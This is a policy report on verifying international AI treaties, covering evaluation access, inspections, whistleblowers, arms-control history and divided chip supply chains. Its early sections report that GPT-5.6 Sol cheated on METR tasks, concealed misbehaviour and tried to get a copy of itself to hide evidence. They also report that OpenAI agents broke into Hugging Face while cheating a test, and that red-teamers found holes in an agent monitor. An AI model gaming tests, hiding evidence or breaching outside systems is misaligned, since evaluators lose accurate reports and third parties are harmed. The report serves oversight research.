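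GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly and sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed this behaviour. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because training could have taught it to avoid detection. METR says tests before release cannot settle whether this has happened, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

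### One test with three results

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how one set of results can support different verdicts. METR gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate of its time horizon depends mostly on how METR scores attempts that involve cheating.

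| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a treaty required special approval for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first scoring rule but would need approval under the other two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the first result puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

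None of the scoring rules is obviously right. If the treaty is meant to track how well a model does honest software work, cheating should count as failure. But finding hidden answers by exploiting flaws in the test environment is a skill that matters for hacking, and a government worried about hacking would not want to score it as zero. States would have to choose the rule before the test, when neither side knows which rule would favour it. They should also keep the full transcripts so that each side can rescore them.

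METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may be reasonable for an evaluator that trusts the developer's figures, but a rival government would have much less reason to trust them.

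OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, because it drew on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An inspectorate would need the right to report its conclusions without the developer's approval.

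### Who has access now

Most outside testing depends on the developer's consent. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then jointly tested one model from each company before release. These tests show that two governments can evaluate an unreleased model together, but the governments were close allies and the companies had volunteered.

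In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final model could not have caught problems like this one, which arose much earlier in development.

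Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access and METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

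Deeper access can reveal things that a test of the model would miss. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. International inspectors could work in much the same way, starting from a state's declarations.

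Other governments have little reason to accept the present arrangements. The companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and what they publish, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. China might still object that METR is an American organisation vouching for American companies.

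The European Union can compel developers to give it access to their models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

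These powers apply to American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, so one government can now legally demand to test a model developed in another's territory. But the Commission's leverage comes from access to the European market, so a developer can avoid it by staying out. The act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Testing open models without permission

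A state needs no permission to test a model whose weights are public. It can download the weights, remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and ask it secret questions, all on its own computers. The testers know exactly which weights they have tested. Their main remaining problems are eliciting the model's capabilities and agreeing on what the score means.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three 2025 evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, all done without the companies' involvement. Governments also run such evaluations. In September 2025, CAISI, a US government center, reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

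The American government was not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, but Chinese researchers can check its result by downloading the same weights and repeating the test, if they know the questions and scoring rules. Rivals can therefore check each other's evaluations of open-weight models without a treaty or a trusted machine.

Testing published weights currently helps the United States more than China, because the most capable American models are closed while leading Chinese developers publish many of theirs. It also works only for models that developers choose to release. Evaluators cannot learn anything certain from DeepSeek's public weights about a stronger model that the company might be using internally or supplying to the Chinese government. Even a company's own website may run a different version of a model from the one it published.

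A state without access to another state's unreleased models would have to rely on intelligence gathering to assess them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that analysts could estimate a secret model's abilities from its effects, such as unusually rapid automation in the economy, but warns that two important uses, cyber operations and the development of better AI, might leave few visible signs.

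## Who would inspect, and how much certainty is enough?

Inspectors, interviewers and whistleblowers need little new technology, so states could use them while engineers are still building devices to monitor chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

Baker and colleagues' clearest example is locating chips. A government could wait for chips that securely report their position, or it could let foreign inspectors into its data centres now to count the chips and install cameras that show whether any leave. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers, which ten inspectors could check in about 21 hours at a minute per server. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors visit data centres during construction to make sure they have no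 hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear facilities.

Verification would require intrusive access, which Scher and Thiergart warn may be politically difficult even though they assume governments are strongly committed to an agreement. It would be easier if only a few countries had most of the chips, because fewer governments would have to allow inspections.

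Access is also a better substitute for some technologies than for others. Inspectors can count chips and trace cables without learning what the chips compute. To tell whether a rack is training a forbidden model, they would have to read the code, and they would still know what they had read after they left. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable today but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

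### Getting people to talk

Large AI projects have many potential informants. Baker and colleagues found that developers publicly name 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as data-centre staff and suppliers.

If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people it would be 18%. A violator would therefore keep the team small and choose its members for loyalty. The chances would also not be independent, since a threat or an appeal to patriotism would affect everyone at once.

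An ordinary hotline would not protect staff from their own government, because encrypted messages don't help someone whose computer is bugged or who is under video surveillance. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected party regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier guards. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so its length would not reveal who had reported something.

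At the office, employees could read their employer's declarations about their own work and say whether the declarations were true. The verifier would not see the declarations, and the employer would not see what the employee was reading. Both sides would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose. For example, employees could describe a suspected violation but not hand over models, data or code. Money or asylum might encourage people to come forward, with rewards paid only for independently confirmed claims.

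Interviews can also catch people who don't intend to reveal anything, because colleagues who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. Scher suggests sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret project to see which researchers or chip owners would take part. He also wants world leaders to declare publicly that joining such a project is a serious offence, even under orders.

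Whistleblowers are most useful where technical monitoring is weakest. Koopmanschap and Barten see whistleblower programmes as a complement to other ways of finding hidden data centres. A state might hide a data centre underwater, where satellites would miss it, but few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, and their employees might report it. Even if AI systems took over the research, people might still have to build and maintain the site.

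### At the gate in Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union station inspectors at one of each other's missile plants. In July 1988, 24 American inspectors moved to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city, and 21 Soviet inspectors moved to Magna, Utah. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter and check what came out, but they could not go inside.

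The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. The Americans therefore had the right to weigh, measure and x-ray railcars big enough to carry an SS-20. They could also have a missile's canister opened for inspection eight times a year.

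The inspectors lived under tight restrictions. An American nurse at the site wrote that 30 people shared a compound of about a hectare. They had to ask a full day in advance to leave, the Soviets often refused, and escorts went with them everywhere.

The arrangement was intrusive but narrow. The Americans could check the rule at the gate from a missile's length and weight, without seeing how the factory worked. At a data centre, guards at the gate could confirm that no chips had left, but checking a limit on training would require access to the computing inside.

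Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that suitable preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. That preparation includes developing affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets. States would also need to set up an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

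### What 33 treaties suggest

At Votkinsk, the inspectors came from the rival state. An AI treaty could instead create a new international body or use inspectors from an existing one. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines which arrangements past treaties chose, using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

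The parties inspected each other in 95% of bilateral cases. Institutional inspectors appeared in 4.9% of bilateral cases and 47.4% of multilateral ones. Two states can inspect each other fairly easily, but a hundred states inspecting each other would need thousands of separate arrangements. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

The tenfold difference rests on very few bilateral cases, since 4.9% can be at most four of the database's 99 mechanisms. Institutional inspectors also accounted for less than half of the multilateral cases, so the data show only a tendency.

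Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other, though the article doesn't give the underlying rates. Examples include the IAEA's cameras and seals, and the 337 facilities built to detect nuclear tests. By contrast, all ten promises not to interfere with a state's own monitoring, such as its satellites, were in bilateral treaties.

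Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three reasons why the comparison with AI falls short:

- The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A chemical weapons inspector can often just test for a banned substance.
- Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would struggle to hire and keep the people it needs.
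- The inspection procedures for chemical weapons date from 1997 and still largely work. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their methods constantly.

One proposal is for a new international organisation that relies mainly on continuous monitoring and sends inspectors when something looks wrong. Baker and colleagues agree that a state may find it easier to trust a third party than a rival. But a new body would take time to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power, which have often supplied the IAEA's information about violations. One possible compromise is for a national verification office to hire citizens of other countries as interviewers.

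For an agreement led by the United States and China, mutual inspection seems the more realistic way to start. Both have strong intelligence services and a reason to watch each other closely. Smaller parties could rely on the two countries to check each other, or join an international body later.

Another problem with short-notice inspections is that someone has to request them. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a state would have to present evidence, possibly secret, and persuade 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. If it failed, it might have to pay for the preparations and could lose its right to make requests, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009).

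Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to demand such inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. That would avoid the diplomatic problem, but inspectors might be travelling constantly if false alarms were frequent.

### Three inspections or seven

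In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake using seismometers, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviets feared the inspectors would be spies.

In 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union three, according to a chronology in Time. In late 1962 Nikita Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four, but the American negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that no interpreter had been present. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven and the Soviets were offering two or three.

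Neither three nor seven inspections a year could have brought anything close to certainty. Suppose that 100 tremors a year looked suspicious and inspectors picked among them at random. Three inspections would give them a 3% chance of visiting the site of a single secret test, and seven would give them a 7% chance. Good seismic data would improve those odds, and even a small risk of being caught might deter a cheat, but no calculation shows that seven inspections would be adequate and three useless.

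That July, Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection. The two countries and Britain then agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have needed inspectors. Underground tests continued for three more decades (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses this episode to argue that what counts as adequate verification is a political choice. Instruments have measurable limits, but governments decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, draws on Nancy Gallagher's dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, which describes people using arguments about verification to promote the security policy they want.

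People who want to block an agreement can exploit real technical uncertainty. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how well that would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, then argue that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Daley expects the same argument over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how fast. Demands for more certainty lead to demands for more access, which make the inspected state more afraid of spying and less willing to agree.

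Governments can also change the standard. In the 1980s the Reagan administration replaced the earlier American requirement of "adequate" verification with a stricter one of "effective" verification, which emphasised on-site inspection, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. The Soviets, who had refused inspectors for decades, still accepted them in the INF treaty of 1987. A demanding standard can therefore produce better verification if the other side is willing to meet it.

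Many technical objections to AI agreements are sound, and Daley's argument shouldn't be used to dismiss them. For example, nobody has shown that inspectors could reliably find 1,000 hidden chips. Daley recommends that both sides test monitoring systems against agreed methods of cheating before they take up negotiating positions, and that they publish the uncertainty in the results. Scientists from many countries did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

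Whether an imperfect agreement is acceptable also depends on the alternatives. An expert panel told President Kennedy to weigh the risks of a test ban against those of the other options. If the alternative is an unrestrained race to build dangerous AI, a state might reasonably accept a detection rate that would look poor in isolation.

### Adding up imperfect checks

Several weak checks can catch most violations when combined. If three checks each catch 60% of violations and fail independently, all three miss only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of violations, so together they catch 93.6%.

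The three checks will catch fewer violations if the same weakness can defeat all of them. In the table, each check still catches 60% of violations overall, but all three fail together in some cases and succeed or fail independently in the rest.

| Violations that defeat all three checks together | How often each check catches the others | Violations caught by at least one check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 93.6% |
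| 10% | 67% | 86.7% |
| 20% | 75% | 78.8% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% |

In the last row, the second and third checks add nothing. A real system could come close to that case if a state, before cheating, looks for a weakness that the checks share.

A small and loyal team could defeat whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all at once, so it is doubtful that these three layers of verification are independent, although Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent". Satellites and intercepted messages depend less on someone being disloyal. It is probably better to combine human sources with instruments, because tampering with an instrument takes skilled accomplices who might talk. Two specialists told Baker and colleagues that there are perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers in the United States and at least 200 serious ones in Europe. A verifier might be able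 to identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to report a violation.

The 60% figure is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how often any of these checks would catch a state trying to evade it.

### Detection in time

Detection also has to come early enough to allow an effective response. Daley says that a regime that detects violations too late "provides information, not a warning". If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has copied the weights, nobody can verify that every copy is gone.

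At a realistic speed, 10,000 H100s take about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors visit a site every 90 days and the run starts at a random time, there is a 32% chance that a visit falls during the run. If they visit every week, at least four visits fall during it. If each visit has an independent 30% chance of exposing the run, four visits have a 76% chance of exposing it, though sometimes only near the end of the run.

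Baker and colleagues estimate that, for most methods, cost rises roughly in proportion to the speed of detection. Beyond some point, extra speed is of little use because governments will take days to decide what to do anyway.

The other parties also need time to respond. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. That makes sense if the danger is an outsider that has chips but must still build a data centre for them. But a violator with 10,000 H100s already running could complete four runs of 10^25 FLOP in that time. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and consequences agreed beforehand, such as closer inspection or loss of market access.

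### When the evidence is unclear

Most alarms will not prove that a party cheated. Suppose one inspected party in 20 is cheating, and a set of checks catches 93.6% of cheats but wrongly flags 5% of honest parties. Out of 1,000 parties, the checks would flag about 47 cheats and 48 honest parties. An alarm would be slightly more likely to be false than true, so it would justify further questions but not sanctions.

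Baker and colleagues suggest responses that become gradually more drastic:

1. Ask for an explanation. Krass, in a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recommended a permanent commission of experts from the parties to settle such questions promptly.
2. Examine the suspicious site or activity more closely, with more samples and interviews. The IAEA sometimes repeats the whole inventory of a nuclear facility.
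3. Use more intrusive methods, such as tests that reveal more than "pass" or "fail". In the end inspectors might read the code.
4. Demand that some or all of the party's AI chips stop while the investigation continues.
5. Impose part of a penalty, so that a state can't build up a large violation from many small, doubtful ones.

An agreement could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation. Blame is harder to assign when a company breaks the rules, since its government may not have been involved. Baker and colleagues would require governments to report violations on their territory and treat silence as a sign of complicity. That could be unfair to a government that didn't know about the violation.

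A dispute at Votkinsk shows how slowly even a cooperative process can move. On 1 March 1990, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans x-ray it because the two sides had not agreed on how to operate the machine. The inspectors watched the railcar in their compound for eight days. The Soviets then removed it and sent out two more railcars without x-rays.

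The Americans measured the railcars by hand, had the first missile's canister opened, and took photographs. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the site working out new procedures. The machine was running by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

A month's delay was tolerable for missiles because three railcars could not change the balance of power. In a month, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A verifier that seriously suspected such a cluster might therefore have to demand a pause before knowing whether anyone had cheated, and an honest operator would lose weeks of computing.

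## What changes when computing power is divided among separate blocs?

A compute bloc is a group of states that share chip suppliers, cloud providers and rules, and are largely cut off from those of another group. By late 2026 the world was partly divided in this way. TSMC in Taiwan still made almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field (2026). But China was building its own chip industry, and the US and Chinese governments were both restricting trade in American chips. Some checks that inspectors might use depend heavily on a shared supply chain, while others hardly do.

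### How unequal the division is

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 ended up there. About 10% ended up in China, including the chips China made itself, and the remaining 18% ended up in other countries.

Other counts put China's share at 5% to 15%. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives about 11% when it measures capacity by electricity use, presumably because the chips in China need more power for the same work. Epoch AI's count of chip clusters in May 2025 gave China 15% and the United States about three quarters. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat such figures for China as lower bounds because public information about its computing infrastructure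 is limited.

Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty about China's share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten list for Chinese owners gives about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's 20.2 million. Epoch's low and high estimates give shares of 7% and 13%.

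Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Huawei depends on a limited supply of high-bandwidth memory and on SMIC, a Shanghai company that makes its processors without the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could be only about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI's projection for memory alone suggests a much higher share, with Nvidia's lead shrinking to 11-fold that year. Huawei's share in 2028 therefore depends a good deal on Chinese memory plants.

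Even the low figures are enough for very large training runs. At 40% of peak speed, 400,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10^26 FLOP in about a week.

### Restrictions on both sides

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In November 2026, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers could get under an approved licence, according to Udinmwen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that on 16 November the Trump administration announced further rules meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Four days later, Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would also be content with no sales at all, according to KJZZ.

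China's Commerce Ministry said the new rules violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, but it has held back so far. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, which chipmakers need.

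Beijing also limits the use of American chips. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expected China to create demand for Huawei by continuing to restrict imports of American AI chips for critical infrastructure. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes this to their efforts to build their own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind.

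### The countries in between

Chinese companies have also rented computing power in other countries. Before the new American rules, IFP forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. Both figures now depend on how thoroughly the United States enforces the rules.

Chips are hard to follow through a third country such as Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Companies also plan data centres of several hundred megawatts in countries including Malaysia, Australia and Japan. Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15% of the world's AI computing power, Europe 5%, and all other countries except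 the United States 11%.

A data centre's chips may be American, its owner Malaysian and its customer Chinese. An agreement would have to settle which government declares the work and which inspectors may check it. If only the host state can admit inspectors and that state has not signed the agreement, a country that has signed could do forbidden training there while declaring every chip on its own territory.

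Cloud providers could report what their customers do, but Ansari points out that a customer can divide its work among several providers and countries. If a run of 10^26 FLOP were split evenly among five providers, each would see only 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under one proposal, every provider would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the limit. This would catch a split run only if the providers pooled their totals, and providers in rival blocs might refuse to do so.

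For now, the United States can set conditions on American chips wherever they go. Avellar and Grunewald note that foreign data centres with a special American approval must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. But tracking chips that foreign companies resell may be impractical without formal cooperation from other governments. The United States has no comparable control over data centres that buy from Huawei. Trump has announced penalties for American companies that build data centres abroad. The penalties could leave host states with fewer American chips and more reason to buy Chinese ones.

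### Three possible worlds

The effects of dividing computing power depend on how far the division goes and who joins an agreement. Verification is simplest if all AI chips come from a single supply chain. It is harder if the United States and China each have a complete chip industry but have agreed to inspections, and hardest if there are several blocs and some are outside the agreement.

| What inspectors rely on | One supply chain | Two blocs with an agreement | Several blocs, some outside |
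|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the chips | A few suppliers' records cover nearly all new chips | Each bloc must open its factories to the other | Outsiders' stocks remain estimates |
| A compute limit that tracks capability | Weakens as training becomes more efficient | Weakens in the same way, and both must restrict research | Outsiders can keep improving methods and share them |
| Repeating declared work | Verifier can use the same type of chip | Needs the rival's chips or an agreed tolerance between makes | Possible only for parties |
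| Detecting undeclared work | Detectors need testing on one family of chips | Detectors need testing on both families | Possible only at parties' sites |
| Trusted equipment | Depends on companies that one side controls | Needs devices that neither side controls | Every additional party has to accept the devices |
| Shared evaluations | Common methods are possible but hard to agree on | Two institutes must agree on tests and scoring | Outsiders' secret models go untested |

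The first case is easier for inspectors but isn't neutral, because the present supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, whose companies follow American export controls. Chinese officials would have to trust records from firms that already refuse to sell to China. They might find a treaty easier to accept if China had its own chips, even though those chips would be harder for others to count.

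### Why suppliers can't count a rival's chips

With a single supply chain, a verifier can check a state's declaration against records held outside that state. TSMC knows how many processors it made, the memory companies know how many memory stacks they sold, and ASML knows where it delivered its machines. If their records differ from the declaration, inspectors have a reason to ask questions.

If SMIC makes a processor and a Chinese firm combines it with Chinese memory, none of those companies has a record of it. ASML could say which older machines it has sold in China, but the same machine can print phone processors or AI chips, and the number of machines doesn't show how many finished chips work.

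Suppose analysts learn that a plant in China processes 2,000 silicon wafers a month for AI chips, and that each wafer has room for 60 large processors. (These numbers are illustrative.) If 30% of the processors work, the plant makes about 430,000 a year. If 60% work, it makes about 860,000. Analysts can't determine from satellite images which figure is right. An inspector inside the plant could count the finished chips and the rejects, but only the Chinese government can let an inspector in.

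As long as Huawei needs memory from South Korean or American companies, those companies' sales give a rough upper limit on how many AI chips it can make, although stockpiles and smuggling make that limit uncertain. Once Chinese factories can supply the memory themselves, foreign sales will no longer indicate the limit.

Two blocs with an agreement could, in principle, halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, which is Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort. A state that has not signed has no such duty, so the parties could only withhold chips and machinery from it or threaten it. Barnett thinks diplomatic and economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few such states. He also warns that enough untracked hardware in those states could make a restraint regime infeasible, and that researchers could move there to escape restrictions on their work.

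Even a small share of chips beyond the reach of verification could perform a large amount of computation. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 3.36 million H100-equivalents to owners outside China that Epoch has not named. If a tenth of these were in states that had not signed the agreement, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about nine days.

States inside the agreement can cause similar problems. Barnett expects that some might stockpile chips before a ban begins, or refuse to include military data centres in the count. A government that had listed every chip would still have to convince its rival that no others existed.

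### What 20% of doubt can hide

Suppose China declares a stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and outside evidence can confirm the figure only to within 20%, or 300,000 chips. At 40% of peak speed, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 300,000 of them would reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten days.

The table shows how long those chips would take to reach other ceilings, and how accurate the count would have to be for the unconfirmed chips to take at least a year.

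| Ceiling on a training run | Time on 300,000 chips | Chips that could reach it in a year | Share of a 1.5 million stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 hours | 79 | 0.005% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 hours | 790 | 0.05% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 days | 7,900 | 0.5% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3 months | 79,000 | 5% |

An error of 5% might be achievable with access to factory records, but 0.5% seems unachievable for anyone estimating a rival's production from outside. A count by itself would be almost useless for the lower ceilings.

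The actual uncertainty about China is larger than in this example. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents. It is based on two estimates. One adds up allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025, then adjusts for false reports and missed cases. The other looks at the sellers of smuggled chips inside China and how much they trade. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal market and be sold, so the two totals should roughly agree. They overlap substantially, which is reassuring, but both depend partly on guesses about unreported cases.

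Most of the unconfirmed chips are probably doing ordinary commercial work, so an uncertain count is not evidence of a hidden giant data centre. If 300,000 of them were in one place, they would draw about 300 megawatts, or twice that if they were as inefficient as the hardware at Huawei's Horinger site, and satellites could probably find them. A violator could scatter them over 30 sites of 10,000, but each site would then need more than nine months to perform 10^26 FLOP unless the sites could train together efficiently. Inspectors therefore need both to count chips and to search for buildings, since each method supports the other.

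Smuggled chips also present a diplomatic problem. Their owners would have to declare to American inspectors equipment obtained in breach of American law. Without some form of amnesty, the owners would have a strong reason not to declare the chips, even if they used them only for permitted work.

### Checking work on another make of chip

Both sides would need a common unit for comparing their chips. Epoch compares chips at 8-bit precision, while the draft treaty compares them at 16-bit. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a chip that runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16 would count for half as much under Epoch's convention as under the treaty's. The choice of convention could change a government's total by hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents.

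Repeating a declared computation depends even more on the hardware. Karvonen and colleagues tested their method on Nvidia chips, so their results do not show how much tolerance for rounding differences inspectors would need between an Nvidia chip and a Huawei one. Inspectors would probably need more tolerance than between two generations of Nvidia chips, because the circuits and the software both differ.

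The sensor studies by Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson all recorded Nvidia chips, so a verifier can learn little from them about how accurate sensors would be on Huawei chips. Some signs of training might carry over. For example, a large training run should produce a slow rhythm in a building's power draw whoever made the chips. Finer details of the current inside a server may not carry over, because they depend on the chip, its memory and its power supply.

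Kimpson's approach seems easier to adapt than a classifier trained on examples of forbidden work. Inspectors could make new reference recordings of permitted work for each make of chip, with the same precautions against tampering.

The first tests would require few chips. Rahman and Tajdari used an average of only 13 chip-hours of recordings per chip type. But Chinese researchers have hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to practise on, while American researchers presumably have far fewer from Huawei. Each government could give the other a few servers for testing, long before they agreed on any limits. Each would have to exempt the servers from its own trade restrictions and accept that its rival would take them apart.

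### Keys that the other side holds

Attestation loses much of its value when each bloc makes its own chips, because each government would receive statements signed with its rival's keys. When both blocs use chips from a single supplier, one of the two governments starts with some confidence in the chips' signatures.

The same objection applies to limits built into the chip. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that would spread 10,000 small security blocks over each chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100. Every block would need a valid licence for the chip to keep running. So many blocks would be hard for a chip's owner to disable, but not for a state whose own company designs and makes the chip. That company could leave a way around the blocks or issue itself extra licences.

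Repurposing the counters that chips already contain would be cheaper. An H100 counts its arithmetic operations and the data moving through its connections. Ansari considers this approach the weakest against an adversary, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and software can access them.

Methods that work with any chip therefore become more important as the blocs separate. Power meters, network taps and jointly guarded rooms do not depend on the chip maker's honesty, and inspectors could use them on old chips that lack security features. Koopmanschap and Barten call it an open question whether such methods can cover every case. Both sides could also build the same FlexHEG guarantee processor and attach it to different AI chips, though each make of chip might need its own connections and software.

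Waiting for better chips is risky because, Ansari warns, the period in which a few companies make all advanced chips is getting shorter. On the development times he cites, on-chip mechanisms would become common only between late 2031 and 2034, even if work had started when he published his survey in April 2026. By then, China may have a much larger chip industry that is under no obligation to include these mechanisms.

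### Separate standards for testing models

Evaluations depend less on chips. A tester can ask a model the same questions whether it runs on Nvidia or Huawei hardware, as long as small numerical differences between the chips don't affect the score. The division between institutions matters more. China is outside the international network of testing institutes, and even the network's members have struggled to get matching scores.

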